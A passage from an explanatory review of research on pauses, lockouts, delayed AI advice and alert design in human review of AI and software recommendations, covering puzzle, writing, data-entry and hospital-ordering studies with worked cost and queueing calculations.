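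How much those 14 seconds matter depends on whether other cases are waiting. At the average speeds in the table, someone under time pressure who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, earning about 21.7 points and dropping about 7.6. If she answered first, she would finish about 22, earning about 16.6 points and dropping about 5.2. Answering first therefore means earning about five fewer points to avoid dropping about two and a half. If patients are waiting, it is worthwhile only when each point dropped does more than twice as much harm as each point earned does good. This calculation takes the two-point difference in score at face value, which favors answering first.

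The puzzle results may also understate how much it can help to answer before seeing the AI's advice. The puzzles were unfamiliar and required careful reasoning, so people without a timer may already have been thinking as carefully as a forcing function is meant to make them. The AI's explanations were also easy to check. A reviewer on her 200th routine approval of the day is less likely to think that carefully without a prompt.

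In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute shifts. Participants who had worked under time pressure also kept up much the same pace after the timers were off.

These drawbacks would matter less if a designer could delay the advice only for people who need the delay. Some participants consistently overrelied on the AI, and their behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second. Under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised these people's scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. It gave the others no clear benefit on hard puzzles and slowed them down. This analysis was exploratory and used only the few dozen people who saw a mixture of formats, so it needs repeating before anyone builds a system on it.

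Holding advice back only some of the time could also make people overrely more on the advice they see immediately. Swaroop and colleagues found this "scarcity effect" when people worked without timers. Those who sometimes saw the advice first, sometimes answered before seeing it and sometimes had no help overrelied more on immediate advice than those who got it immediately every time. The researchers did not find the effect under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

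Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found that time mattered in a similar way in essay writing. When participants had too little time, those who could use an LLM from the start wrote better essays than those who had to begin alone. When time was ample, those who began alone wrote better essays, though the researchers describe that result only as a trend. Extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began alone and helped the others only modestly. Given enough time, people who gained access to the LLM late also showed less "myside bias" (favouring arguments for one's own position) than people who never had access, while making a similar number of arguments.

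People need enough time to finish their own judgement before they can compare it with the AI's advice. If the deadline comes before they finish, they have neither a sound answer nor enough time to use the advice. Someone with 40 seconds to act may do worse if the system withholds its advice for 30 seconds than if it shows the advice immediately.

### Waiting compared with working

If the benefit comes from forming a judgement, a timer is a crude way to encourage that, because some people finish thinking before it ends and others don't think about the problem at all. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the thinking. Their 398 participants used summaries of four sources to write an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week. They then judged, without AI, eight passages based on the same sources,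 four of which contained either a misreported fact or a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence.

The researchers used a chatbot with two modes. One gave guidance but would not write the text, and the other wrote text on request. There were four conditions:

- **Human-only:** participants had no AI.
- **Standard chatbot:** the text-writing mode was available from the start.
- **Engage-to-Unlock:** participants began with the guidance mode. The writing mode became available once their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it, as judged by a language model. A progress ring showed how close they were.
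- **Time-matched:** participants also began with guidance, but the writing mode was due to arrive after the same delay that a particular Engage-to-Unlock participant had experienced, whatever they had written themselves.

The time-matched group controls for the effect of waiting. If it did as well as the Engage-to-Unlock group, tying the delay to the writer's own effort would have added no benefit.

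| | Human-only | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Total minutes | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Prompts to the AI | none | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay matching AI text | none | 47% | 27% | 25% |

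The Engage-to-Unlock group spent almost five minutes longer writing than the standard chatbot group and almost five minutes less judging the passages, so their total time was about the same. They reported more effort but not significantly more frustration. Su and colleagues suggest that the early work gave them a better grasp of the sources, which they could use later. The Engage-to-Unlock group was no more accurate overall in judging the passages. When they spotted a flaw, they named its type correctly more often (90% against 78%), but the share of all flaws they both found and correctly named did not differ significantly (44% against 38%).

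The comparison with the time-matched group gives less support to the idea that work matters more than waiting. Engage-to-Unlock participants sent more prompts and judged the passages about three minutes faster. But the two groups spent almost the same time writing, reported similar effort and took a similar share of their essays from the AI. They also found and correctly named almost the same share of the flaws, 44% and 45%. The researchers emphasize accuracy per minute, but because accuracy hardly differed between the groups, that measure mostly reflects the difference in speed.

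The control group also had problems. The researchers recruited it later, so assignment was not random, and 34 of its 94 members never received the writing mode. Twelve finished too early, eight had been matched with someone who never unlocked it, and a software fault stopped the unlock for another 14. Both groups could use the guidance mode from the start, so nobody had to wait without any help, and the experiment compared two ways of withholding one AI capability.

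A timer can't guarantee thought. Of the 60 time-matched participants who received the writing mode, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting argument when it arrived, and 16 of those had written nothing. They had waited as long as their counterparts without doing the same work, or at least without writing it down.

The study is only indirect evidence about urgent decisions. It tested writing tasks with a suggested time of 20 minutes each and no enforced deadline, and nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation before the situation changed. Few people in Tan and colleagues' experiment used the wait productively. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for asking people to do something during a pause, but none of these experiments has shown that required work prevents more errors than a wait of equal length. The meal experiment included both kinds of design and found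 no significant difference between them.

### A small change credited with a large effect

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, has written of her disappointment at reading that researchers improved decisions merely by interrupting people. She accepts that the problems are important and the work may be rigorous, but thinks "small nudge, big effect" findings deserve some caution. Such findings can hide the different reasons people are careless and the different ways they respond to an interruption.

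The effects found so far for AI advice are not especially large. In the meal experiment, overreliance in choosing an ingredient fell by about a third of a standard deviation, and accuracy across all questions hardly changed. The larger risk is misjudging what caused an improvement. If a company adds an elaborate explanation to its software and people must stop to read it, they may catch more errors because of the pause rather than the explanation.

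Hullman suggests using the interruption as a baseline that more complicated tools should have to beat, since its effect estimates how much people gain just by paying attention. Su and colleagues' time-matched group serves as the same kind of baseline for a delay. The Engage-to-Unlock design beat it on speed but not on accuracy.

She also thinks the harder problems arise when people do deliberate but start from mistaken beliefs. An analyst convinced that criminals never steal small sums will mark a small fraudulent payment as legitimate before she sees the software's proposal. If the software then flags the payment as fraud, she may well overrule it for the same reason, however long she had to wait.

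## Pauses between a recommendation and its execution

A pause can also come after a person has seen the machine's recommendation but before it takes effect. By then it is too late to prevent anchoring, so the pause has to make the person doubt an answer they have already seen. Most of the good evidence comes from people checking their own entries, where mistakes are easy to recognize once they look, and there is less evidence on AI advice.

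### Lockouts of a few seconds

In both lockout experiments, Gould and colleagues had people copy six-digit numbers from an on-screen list. After typing each number, participants pressed a key that moved it to a second box, where they were told to check it. The "confirm" button stayed disabled until the lockout ended. Occasionally, the software secretly swapped two of the middle digits during the move. The researchers planted these errors because people rarely mistype numbers, and because an accurate typist who never checked would otherwise look careful.

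In the laboratory, 32 students each entered 240 numbers, 16 of them with planted errors. The last two columns cover the other 224.

| Lockout | Planted errors corrected | Own typing errors corrected | Entries still wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34% | about half | 1.4% |
| 3 seconds | 62% | 85% | 0.4% |
| 6 seconds | 65% | 77% | 0.8% |

Students with no lockout let two-thirds of the planted errors through, even though they could have checked for as long as they liked. A three-second lockout nearly doubled the catch rate. A six-second lockout raised it by only three more percentage points, and students in that group caught a smaller share of their own typing errors than those with three seconds. Each group had only 10 or 11 people, so the differences between three and six seconds may be due to chance, but the gains seem to level off.

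The three-second lockout reduced wrong entries by about one in every 100 ordinary entries, with five minutes of enforced waiting over those 100 entries. The added time may have been somewhat less, because people would have spent part of the wait on the entry anyway. On the 70th entry, one student noticed that they could save time by typing one digit, moving to the second box and typing the other five during the lockout. The researchers excluded this student's data.

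For the online experiment, Gould and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They analysed data from 195 people, who each made 80 entries with eight planted errors and had a lockout of zero to ten seconds. Longer lockouts again reduced the number of errors people missed. According to the fitted models, each extra second cut the expected number of missed errors by about 5% online, compared with about 11% in the laboratory. Differences between people were much larger, with 49 workers catching none of the planted errors and 37 catching all of them.

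Nobody in the laboratory switched to another window during a lockout, but 91 online workers did, 880 times in all, and 26 of them did so at least ten times each. The researchers' model predicts fewer than two switches per person per session for lockouts of up to 3.1 seconds, fewer than five for up to 6.5 seconds, and fewer than ten for up to 9.0 seconds. Workers probably turned away from the task more often than these figures suggest, since the software could not detect them picking up a phone.

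Gould and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to this switching. That is plausible, but they do not report whether workers who switched missed more errors than workers who stayed, and 104 of the 195 workers never left the window during a lockout. The online workers also had no experimenter nearby, which may have made them less careful in other ways. The workers' own accounts do not settle the question, because their most common response to the statement that they had used the wait to check was "strongly agree".

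For a check this simple, a lockout of about three seconds seems a sensible starting point. The researchers think a shorter one might be enough where people recognize the numbers and care about getting them right. Longer lockouts also made people more frustrated.

### Identity checks in hospital ordering

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs and tests through software, where they can easily place an order in the wrong patient's record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, a paper from January 2026, describes a case in which someone ordered psychotropic drugs for a newborn after confusing the baby's record with the mother's. Several hospitals have added a pause to catch such mistakes. These pauses check a person's entries rather than an AI's advice, but they show what happens when professionals meet the same pause every day for years.

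*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied five emergency departments in New York. At the start of every ordering session, a dialog made doctors wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. The researchers counted an order as wrong-patient if someone cancelled it and soon re-entered it for another patient. By this measure, wrong-patient orders fell by 30%. NEJM Clinician gives the rates as 2.0 per 1,000 orders before the change and 1.4 after.

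After two years the rate was still 24.8% below its starting point, so most of the benefit remained long after users had become familiar with the dialog. The researchers did not assign departments at random, so other explanations are possible. But they still found the initial fall when they used inpatients as a comparison group, so a general improvement in ordering is unlikely to explain it.

Doctors looked at the dialog for an average of 4.2 seconds, and Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one wrong-patient order took 1.5 hours of physician time, or about 1,300 dialogs. According to NEJM Clinician, the dialog added an average of 2.1 minutes to a shift, which works out to one prevented order about every 43 shifts.

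Whether that is worthwhile depends on the kind of order. The Hospitalist reports that 41% of the cancelled orders were for diagnostic procedures, 21% for medications and the rest for nursing and miscellaneous tasks. If the dialog prevented every kind equally well, preventing one wrong medication order took about seven hours. The count includes only mistakes that someone noticed and corrected, but the dialog presumably also prevented some that would have gone unnoticed, which are the most dangerous.

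The identity-check dialog appears only when a doctor starts an order, so it can't help when a doctor reads the wrong record without ordering anything. *Developing updated and new guidance* describes such a case, in which a man in cardiac arrest died after his team opened another patient's record by mistake and followed the "do not resuscitate" order in it.

### Whether time or effort does the work

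Green's doctors had to both wait and confirm something, so the results can't show which helped. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, ran a randomized trial of two designs that required different amounts of effort. Doctors clicked to confirm the patient's identity in one and retyped it in the other. The trial covered nearly 3.3 million orders from 4,028 doctors and other staff in four hospitals, according to ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012). ECRI, a patient-safety organization, describes the reductions in wrong-patient orders from both designs as substantial. The US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet (2014), singles out retyping for a significant reduction.

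Even if retyping clearly prevented more errors, that would not prove that effort matters more than time, because retyping also takes longer. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that Adelman's retyping design added 6.6 seconds per session. A similar design in that paper's own emergency department added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 for staff who knew the system better. Wrong-patient orders there fell by 35% during an eight-week pilot. In Green's study, doctors spent 4.2 seconds on a dialog that required no typing, and their errors fell by 30%. The hospitals and methods differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little sign that typing has much benefit beyond that of the added time.

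Part of an identity dialog's benefit may come from reminding the doctor whose record is open, rather than from the time or effort it requires. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients. Wrong-patient orders were significantly less common when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the screen, although the photograph added no delay and required no response. The study was observational, so patients with photographs may have differed from those without.

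A reminder isn't always enough, though. Gould and colleagues cite an earlier number-entry experiment in which adding a checking step with no enforced wait did not reduce errors. None of these studies separated the explanations, which would require a hospital to compare the same dialog with no delay, with a delay, and with retyping that takes as long as the delay.

The results also depend on how easy the error is to see. A doctor who notices the wrong name knows at once that the order is wrong, and a typist can compare two numbers in a second or two. Someone reviewing an AI's diagnosis has no correct answer to compare it with, so a three-second pause is unlikely to be enough.

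### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now produce a plan of the steps they propose to follow, which the user can review. Reviewing a plan takes judgement, because it can look sensible yet leave out something essential. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing functions help. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans: an incorrect step in one, a missing necessary step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third. Each error carried over into the draft.

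Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to choose a step and identify an assumption the AI had made in proposing it. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group just clicked "proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

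People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest planted errors, and people who answered the "what if" question overlooked the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either question works better than a plain button. Answering both questions did not significantly reduce errors either. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although it had the worst results.

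A second analysis makes even the advantage of the assumptions question doubtful. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, and found that the odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions question as in the control group. The order of all four groups in the model is the reverse of their order in the raw figures. Accurate feedback is also more likely on plans with errors in the model, but less likely in the raw figures. The researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in the model, which would explain both reversals, but they present the result as genuine.

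The experiment also did not test the main advantage of checking a plan, which is that a person can stop a mistake before the AI acts on it, because the AI had already written the draft. Checking the plan of a program that deletes files or sends payments could prevent far more harm per error caught, but the experiment included no such program.

### The number of pauses per error caught

Green's dialog appeared about 1,300 times for each error it prevented, and nearly all of those appearances interrupted a doctor who had the right patient. A selective pause appears only when some trigger suggests that it is needed. How much time this saves depends on how well the trigger separates wrong recommendations from right ones, and on how rare the wrong ones are:

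pauses per extra error caught = (p × s + (1 − p) × f) / (p × s × g)

- p is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- s is the share of wrong recommendations that set off a pause.
- f is the share of right recommendations that also set one off.
- g is the rise in the catch rate that the pause produces.

Suppose a pause raises the reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 60%. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 recommendations with some invented triggers.

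| Machine's error rate | When the pause appears | Pauses | Extra errors caught | Pauses per extra error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | Every time | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | On 80% of wrong and 10% of right recommendations | 135 | 8 | 17 |
| 5% | On 80% of wrong and 30% of right recommendations | 325 | 8 | 41 |
| 5% | On a random 20% | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| 1% | Every time | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| 1% | On 80% of wrong and 10% of right recommendations | 107 | 1.6 | 67 |

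When errors are rare, a trigger that pauses 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones will mostly pause correct ones, because there are so many more of them. Per 1,000 recommendations, 95 of its 135 pauses are false alarms at an error rate of 5%, and 99 of 107 are at 1%. A designer therefore usually saves more pauses by reducing false alarms than by finding the last few errors. A random trigger saves time only by catching fewer errors, and the pause time per error caught stays the same.

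The better trigger still leaves ten of the 50 wrong recommendations without a pause, so reviewers catch two fewer errors than if they paused every time. That may be too many if a single error can kill someone. The loss could be larger if reviewers come to treat the absence of a pause as a sign that the recommendation is safe. Suppose a trigger finds only half of the 50 errors and the pauses lead to five extra catches. If reviewers' catch rate on the other 25 falls by 20 percentage points, they miss five more errors there, which cancels the benefit. Swaroop and colleagues' scarcity effect, in which people relied more on immediate advice when they got it only some of the time, suggests that this could happen.

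A trigger can also work by identifying when a person is most likely to accept a bad recommendation. Such a trigger raises g, the benefit of each pause, even if it can't distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

### Pausing when trust is high

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used this second approach. In their preliminary study, doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly, compared with 8% when they trusted it less. If a pause halved both figures, it would prevent 13 bad acceptances per 100 wrong diagnoses among trusting doctors but only four among the rest. Doctors with low trust also rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, so encouraging them to doubt it further could do harm.

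The researchers tested the pause itself on members of the public, not doctors. Each participant answered 30 school science questions with two options, in the following steps:

1. The participant chose an answer unaided, after a wait of at least ten seconds.
2. The screen showed a simulated AI's answer and its confidence.
3. The participant made a final choice.
4. The screen showed the correct answer, and the participant rated their trust in the AI from zero to ten.

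When a participant's last trust rating was above eight, the software made them wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's answer and making the final choice. The AI was right 71% of the time, and people working alone were right 67%. Each version of the experiment had 30 participants.

Srinivasan and Thomason report that the pause reduced overreliance and improved final decisions when trust was high, but they show the size of the effect only in a chart. Their headline figures, up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy, come from showing people explanations. Some of those explanations came with a compulsory 15-second wait, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the explanations.

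The result is encouraging because the pause seems to have helped even though everyone had already given a first answer before seeing the advice. But the result rests on few people and even fewer cases, since it counts only those in which a highly trusting person had first disagreed with the AI. The researchers pooled these cases across participants, which gives more weight to people who contributed more of them. School science questions with two possible answers are also unlike most professional decisions.

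They also tried a ten-second delay before showing the advice to people whose trust was low, with a message that the AI was thinking. They hoped the delay would make people take the advice more seriously, but it did little to reduce underreliance.

In practice, the hardest part may be knowing when trust is high. Participants reported their trust after every question, which a busy doctor is unlikely to do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from the record of the session, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five questions. They scored each method by F1, which runs from zero to one and combines the share of high-trust moments a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best method scored just under 0.5, which could mean that it missed about half of the high-trust moments and that about half of its alarms were false. If half of the pauses in the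 invented example above went to doctors with lower trust, the pauses would stop doctors from accepting about eight or nine of every 100 wrong diagnoses, instead of 13.

These methods also used the correct answer to each question, which participants saw immediately. A doctor may not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right, which would leave a system with even less information.

### Pausing when the machine is uncertain

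Software can measure its own confidence more easily than a person's trust. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2022), which Srinivasan and Thomason cite as work on promoting deliberation, explored adjusting how long people get to decide based on the AI's confidence. Reviewers could then spend their time on doubtful cases and move quickly through the rest.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine a milder version for lending and criminal justice in the United Kingdom. The person always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

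H = −q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

Here q is the probability that the model assigns to one of two outcomes. H is zero when the model is certain and one when it considers both outcomes equally likely. A threshold of 0.88, for example, would flag every loan applicant whose risk of default the model estimates at between about 30% and 70%. The lender can continue despite the flag, so she pauses only if she chooses to.

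Sargeant and colleagues wrote a legal analysis, not an experiment, and they give several reasons to doubt that the extra thought would improve decisions. Nobody can look up whether an applicant will default next year, so the lender may have no better information than the model. They also cite evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage.

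Members of groups with little data may also get more flags, because models tend to be less certain about them. If lenders treat a flag as a reason to refuse, they may turn down people whom the model would have accepted. Sargeant and colleagues still consider flags legally preferable to hiding uncertain predictions, which would send some applicants through a separate process without AI assistance.

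An uncertainty trigger also has a more basic weakness, which it shares with Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus: it misses errors that the machine makes with high confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI makes this easy to calculate. For each answer, the software picked a confidence level at random between 50% and 95%. In one version the confidence was honest, so that answers with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time. In another it was inflated, and answers with 95% confidence were right only about 80% of the time. Suppose a designer adds a pause to every answer with a confidence below 70%. The researchers' formulas then give these averages per 100 answers:

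| | Honest confidence | Inflated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pauses | 44 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 28 | 35 |
| Wrong answers with a pause | 18 | 19 |
| Wrong answers without a pause | 10 | 16 |

Even when confidence matches accuracy, more than a third of the wrong answers get no pause, because many answers have 80% confidence and one in five of those is wrong. The trigger is also not very selective. It takes 2.5 pauses to reach each wrong answer, compared with 3.6 if every answer got a pause. Raising the threshold to 80% would leave only about four wrong answers without a pause, but two-thirds of all answers would get one.

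When the machine's stated confidence is inflated, the number of pauses is the same, but 16 wrong answers go through without one. Better calibration, which means adjusting the stated confidence to match how often the machine is right, would show the designer that confident answers need more checking, but it might not identify which ones are wrong. If the software misreads a payee's name, it also bases its confidence on the misread name, so the trigger for a pause needs information from elsewhere, such as a second reading of the original document.

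## How a pause can cause errors

A pause can cause errors as well as prevent them. People may lose their place in a task, or see the same prompt so often that they stop reading it. Other cases pile up behind the paused one, and the facts may change before anyone acts.

### Losing one's place

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. Their 300 students repeatedly worked through seven small judgements in a fixed order, one for each letter of UNRAVEL. For example, at U they pressed a key for underlined or italic text, and at R they pressed a key for red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, a box appeared and they had to type a few characters before continuing. Doing the wrong step counted as a sequence error.

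| Interruption | Average length | Sequence errors on the next step | Sequence errors on later steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typing two letters | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Typing four letters or digits | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |

That is about one extra error for every 43 of the shorter interruptions and every 25 of the longer ones. The effect lasted for only one step. Students who chose the right step also answered it as accurately as usual, so the interruption had not made them careless in general. The lost time can't explain the errors either, because typing two letters took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues think the typing drew attention away from the step the students had just done, which they needed to remember to find the next one. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat that step than to skip one, and a nurse who did the same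 might give a second dose of a drug.

A pause after an interruption can instead reduce errors. In *Recovering from an interruption*, Brumby, Cox and colleagues (2013) interrupted people's data entry with mental arithmetic. People made fewer errors on resuming when the software locked them out of the data entry for ten seconds after the arithmetic. The researchers attribute this to the lockout preventing fast, inaccurate restarts.

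These results are consistent given what people did during the pause. Altmann's students had to work on something else, but Brumby's participants had already finished the other task when the lockout began, so they could use the ten seconds to remember where they had been. Altmann and Trafton (2015) support this explanation in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*. They gave 150 people the UNRAVEL task and left the screen blank for one second after about half of the steps. Sequence errors were about 14% less common with the blank second than without it. People also answered about a quarter of a second faster after it, which made up for only part of the delay.

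An empty pause can therefore help people keep their place, but one filled with unrelated work can make them lose it. Requiring a reviewer to type a random code to prove she is awake risks making her lose her place. So does a lockout long enough that she switches to another task, as some online workers did in Gould and colleagues' study.

A pause is most likely to cause errors when people have to remember the sequence of steps unaided. The UNRAVEL task is designed to hide every clue to the next step, so it probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary office software. In earlier experiments, many with richer displays, interruptions usually slowed people down without causing more errors. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found that interruptions did not make people's choices worse overall, although people seemed to continue with only part of the information they had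 seen before the interruption.

### Pausing between subtasks

The usual remedy is to delay the pause until the person is between two parts of the work. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short jobs such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. A side task of about 20 seconds appeared halfway through some jobs and between others. People made about 0.22 errors per job when the side task came halfway through and 0.11 when it came between jobs. They were also more annoyed and anxious when interrupted halfway through.

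People in the mid-job group, though, made about as many errors on uninterrupted jobs as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people were holding some attention back for the next interruption. If so, a selective pause that can appear at any moment might cause errors even in cases where it never appears. Showing the pause only at a fixed point in each case would avoid some of those errors.

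Research on error notices suggests roughly how large a break people need. Marr and Floyd (1990), in *The Effects of Error Notification Timing on Error Correction*, studied 11 professional data-entry operators for about seven hours each. When an operator made a mistake, the program sounded a tone, erased the field and made the operator retype it. The notice came immediately, at the end of the field, or at the end of the line. Error rates are per 100 keystrokes.

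| Timing of notice | Errors in normal typing | Errors while correcting | Seconds to respond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediately | 2.44 | 4.11 | 2.0 |
| End of field | 2.78 | 4.56 | 2.5 |
| End of line | 1.72 | 1.85 | 3.8 |

Each group had only three or four operators, so individual differences could easily distort the results, and the end-of-line operators were more accurate from the start. A fairer comparison is between each group's corrections and its own normal typing. By that measure, operators made about 70% more errors while correcting after an immediate notice, 64% more after an end-of-field notice, and only 8% more after an end-of-line notice. The researchers had expected the end of a field to be a good place to interrupt, but it was no better than interrupting mid-word. The end-of-line operators took longer to respond, partly because they had to find the mistake again.

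Waiting for a break to report a mistake is a bad idea if everything the person does next depends on that mistake. Marr and Floyd describe a 1975 study by Segal in which people typed permutations of five letters under certain rules. They worked faster and more accurately with immediate error notices, which kept them from building on a wrong start. When they typed the names of American states, where one wrong letter doesn't affect the next, immediate notices saved time but led to more errors.

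For an approval screen, this suggests placing the pause after the reviewer has read the whole case and before she confirms, with the case still visible. If an interruption must come mid-review, a warning may help. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, found that people given eight seconds' notice resumed a complicated planning task faster than people given none. The study had only 17 participants, and those without a warning got faster at resuming with practice.

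### Prompts people stop reading

Approving a prompt without reading it saves a few seconds and usually causes no harm. After this happens repeatedly with similar prompts, people respond to them less, which psychologists call habituation.

People's checking can decline within half an hour. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to identify the occupations described in 50 short biographies, with an AI's suggestion above each. The AI was wrong on one in every five. According to the fitted models, people who did all 50 in one sitting went from about 24 seconds per biography to about ten, and their overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points. Practice could explain the speed, but should not make people accept more wrong answers.

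Breaks did not clearly reduce overreliance. Other participants did the task in ten sessions of five biographies, at least an hour apart. Their overreliance was higher on average. It still rose over time for those who also saw the AI's explanations and fell slightly for those who didn't, but each group was small. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether people got tired of the task or came to trust the AI more.

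Doctors often override drug safety alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found override rates from 49% to 96%. A doctor who overrides an alert may have read it and had a good reason to continue, so these rates don't directly measure inattention. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode about half of alerts and that about half of those overrides were appropriate.

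AI agents now show programmers similar prompts, such as a request to run a command or change a file. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and treats this as a sign of fatigue. This rate is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if few were harmful.

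The main remedy is to show fewer prompts and make the important ones look different. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction rules. Doctors heeded 29% of moderately severe alerts at the hospital that varied the form of its alerts by severity, and 10% at the one that did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and doctors at both still disregarded most of these alerts.

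Repetition also seems to matter. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more per visit and as more of these were repeats for the same patient. They did not find that responses to newly introduced alerts faded with time. Similarly, the hospital identity dialog that Green and colleagues studied kept most of its benefit for two years. Long use alone may therefore do less damage than repeating alerts people have already dealt with.

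Anthropic has tried to remove the need for coding agents to ask permission. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that limits which files and network connections the agent can reach, so that it can work freely inside those limits. Permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's own use, but this figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Waiting lines

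When one reviewer handles a steady stream of cases, a pause on one case also delays the cases behind it. Suppose cases arrive at random, on average one a minute, and review times also vary at random around a mean of 40 seconds. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review:

mean total delay = S / (1 − S/G)

- S is the mean review time.
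- G is the mean gap between arrivals, here 60 seconds.
- S/G is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

If reviews take 40 seconds on average, the reviewer is busy two-thirds of the time and the mean total delay is 40 / (1/3), or 120 seconds. If a pause raises the mean review time to 50 seconds, she is busy five-sixths of the time and the delay is 50 / (1/6), or 300 seconds. The ten extra seconds of review add three minutes to the mean total delay, and the average number of cases waiting or under review rises from two to five.

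This happens because random arrivals come in clusters. The reviewer can't save idle minutes for a busy spell, and the pause uses up the spare time she would have needed to catch up. If cases arrived every 50 seconds instead of every 60, the mean delay would settle at 200 seconds without the pause, but with it she would have no spare time and the line would keep growing.

The formula assumes that the longer reviews vary as much, relative to their mean, as the shorter ones. A lockout that adds exactly ten seconds to every case makes them vary slightly less, and a more general formula gives 255 seconds instead of 300. We can use the same mathematics to compare some remedies.

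| Arrangement | Share of time each reviewer is busy | Mean total delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| No pause, 40-second reviews | 67% | 120 seconds |
| Mean review time raised to 50 seconds | 83% | 300 seconds |
| Exactly ten seconds added to every case | 83% | 255 seconds |
| Exactly ten seconds added to a random fifth of cases | 70% | 136 seconds |
| 50-second reviews, two reviewers sharing one line | 42% | 61 seconds |

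Pausing on fewer cases removes most of the added delay, but choosing those cases at random also catches fewer errors (see the earlier table of triggers). Adding a second reviewer makes the wait shorter than it was before the pause was introduced, but requires paying another salary. These results come from a model rather than workplace measurements, and real cases may arrive in worse clusters than in the model.

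A designer who ignores the line of waiting cases can badly misjudge whether a pause is worthwhile. In the earlier example of when a pause helps, each second of delay added a 0.1% chance of missing the deadline, so a ten-second pause would seem to cause one late action per 100 cases. If the pause really adds 180 seconds to the average wait, the same rate gives 18 late actions per 100 cases. The reviewer may also hurry as the line grows, and in Swaroop and colleagues' study, people solving puzzles overrelied on AI advice more under time pressure.

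### Action that comes too late

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes how a successful pause delayed patients' treatment. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia to two groups. When someone in the first group ordered the two drugs together, an alert blocked the order in nearly all circumstances. The second group followed the hospitals' usual practice.

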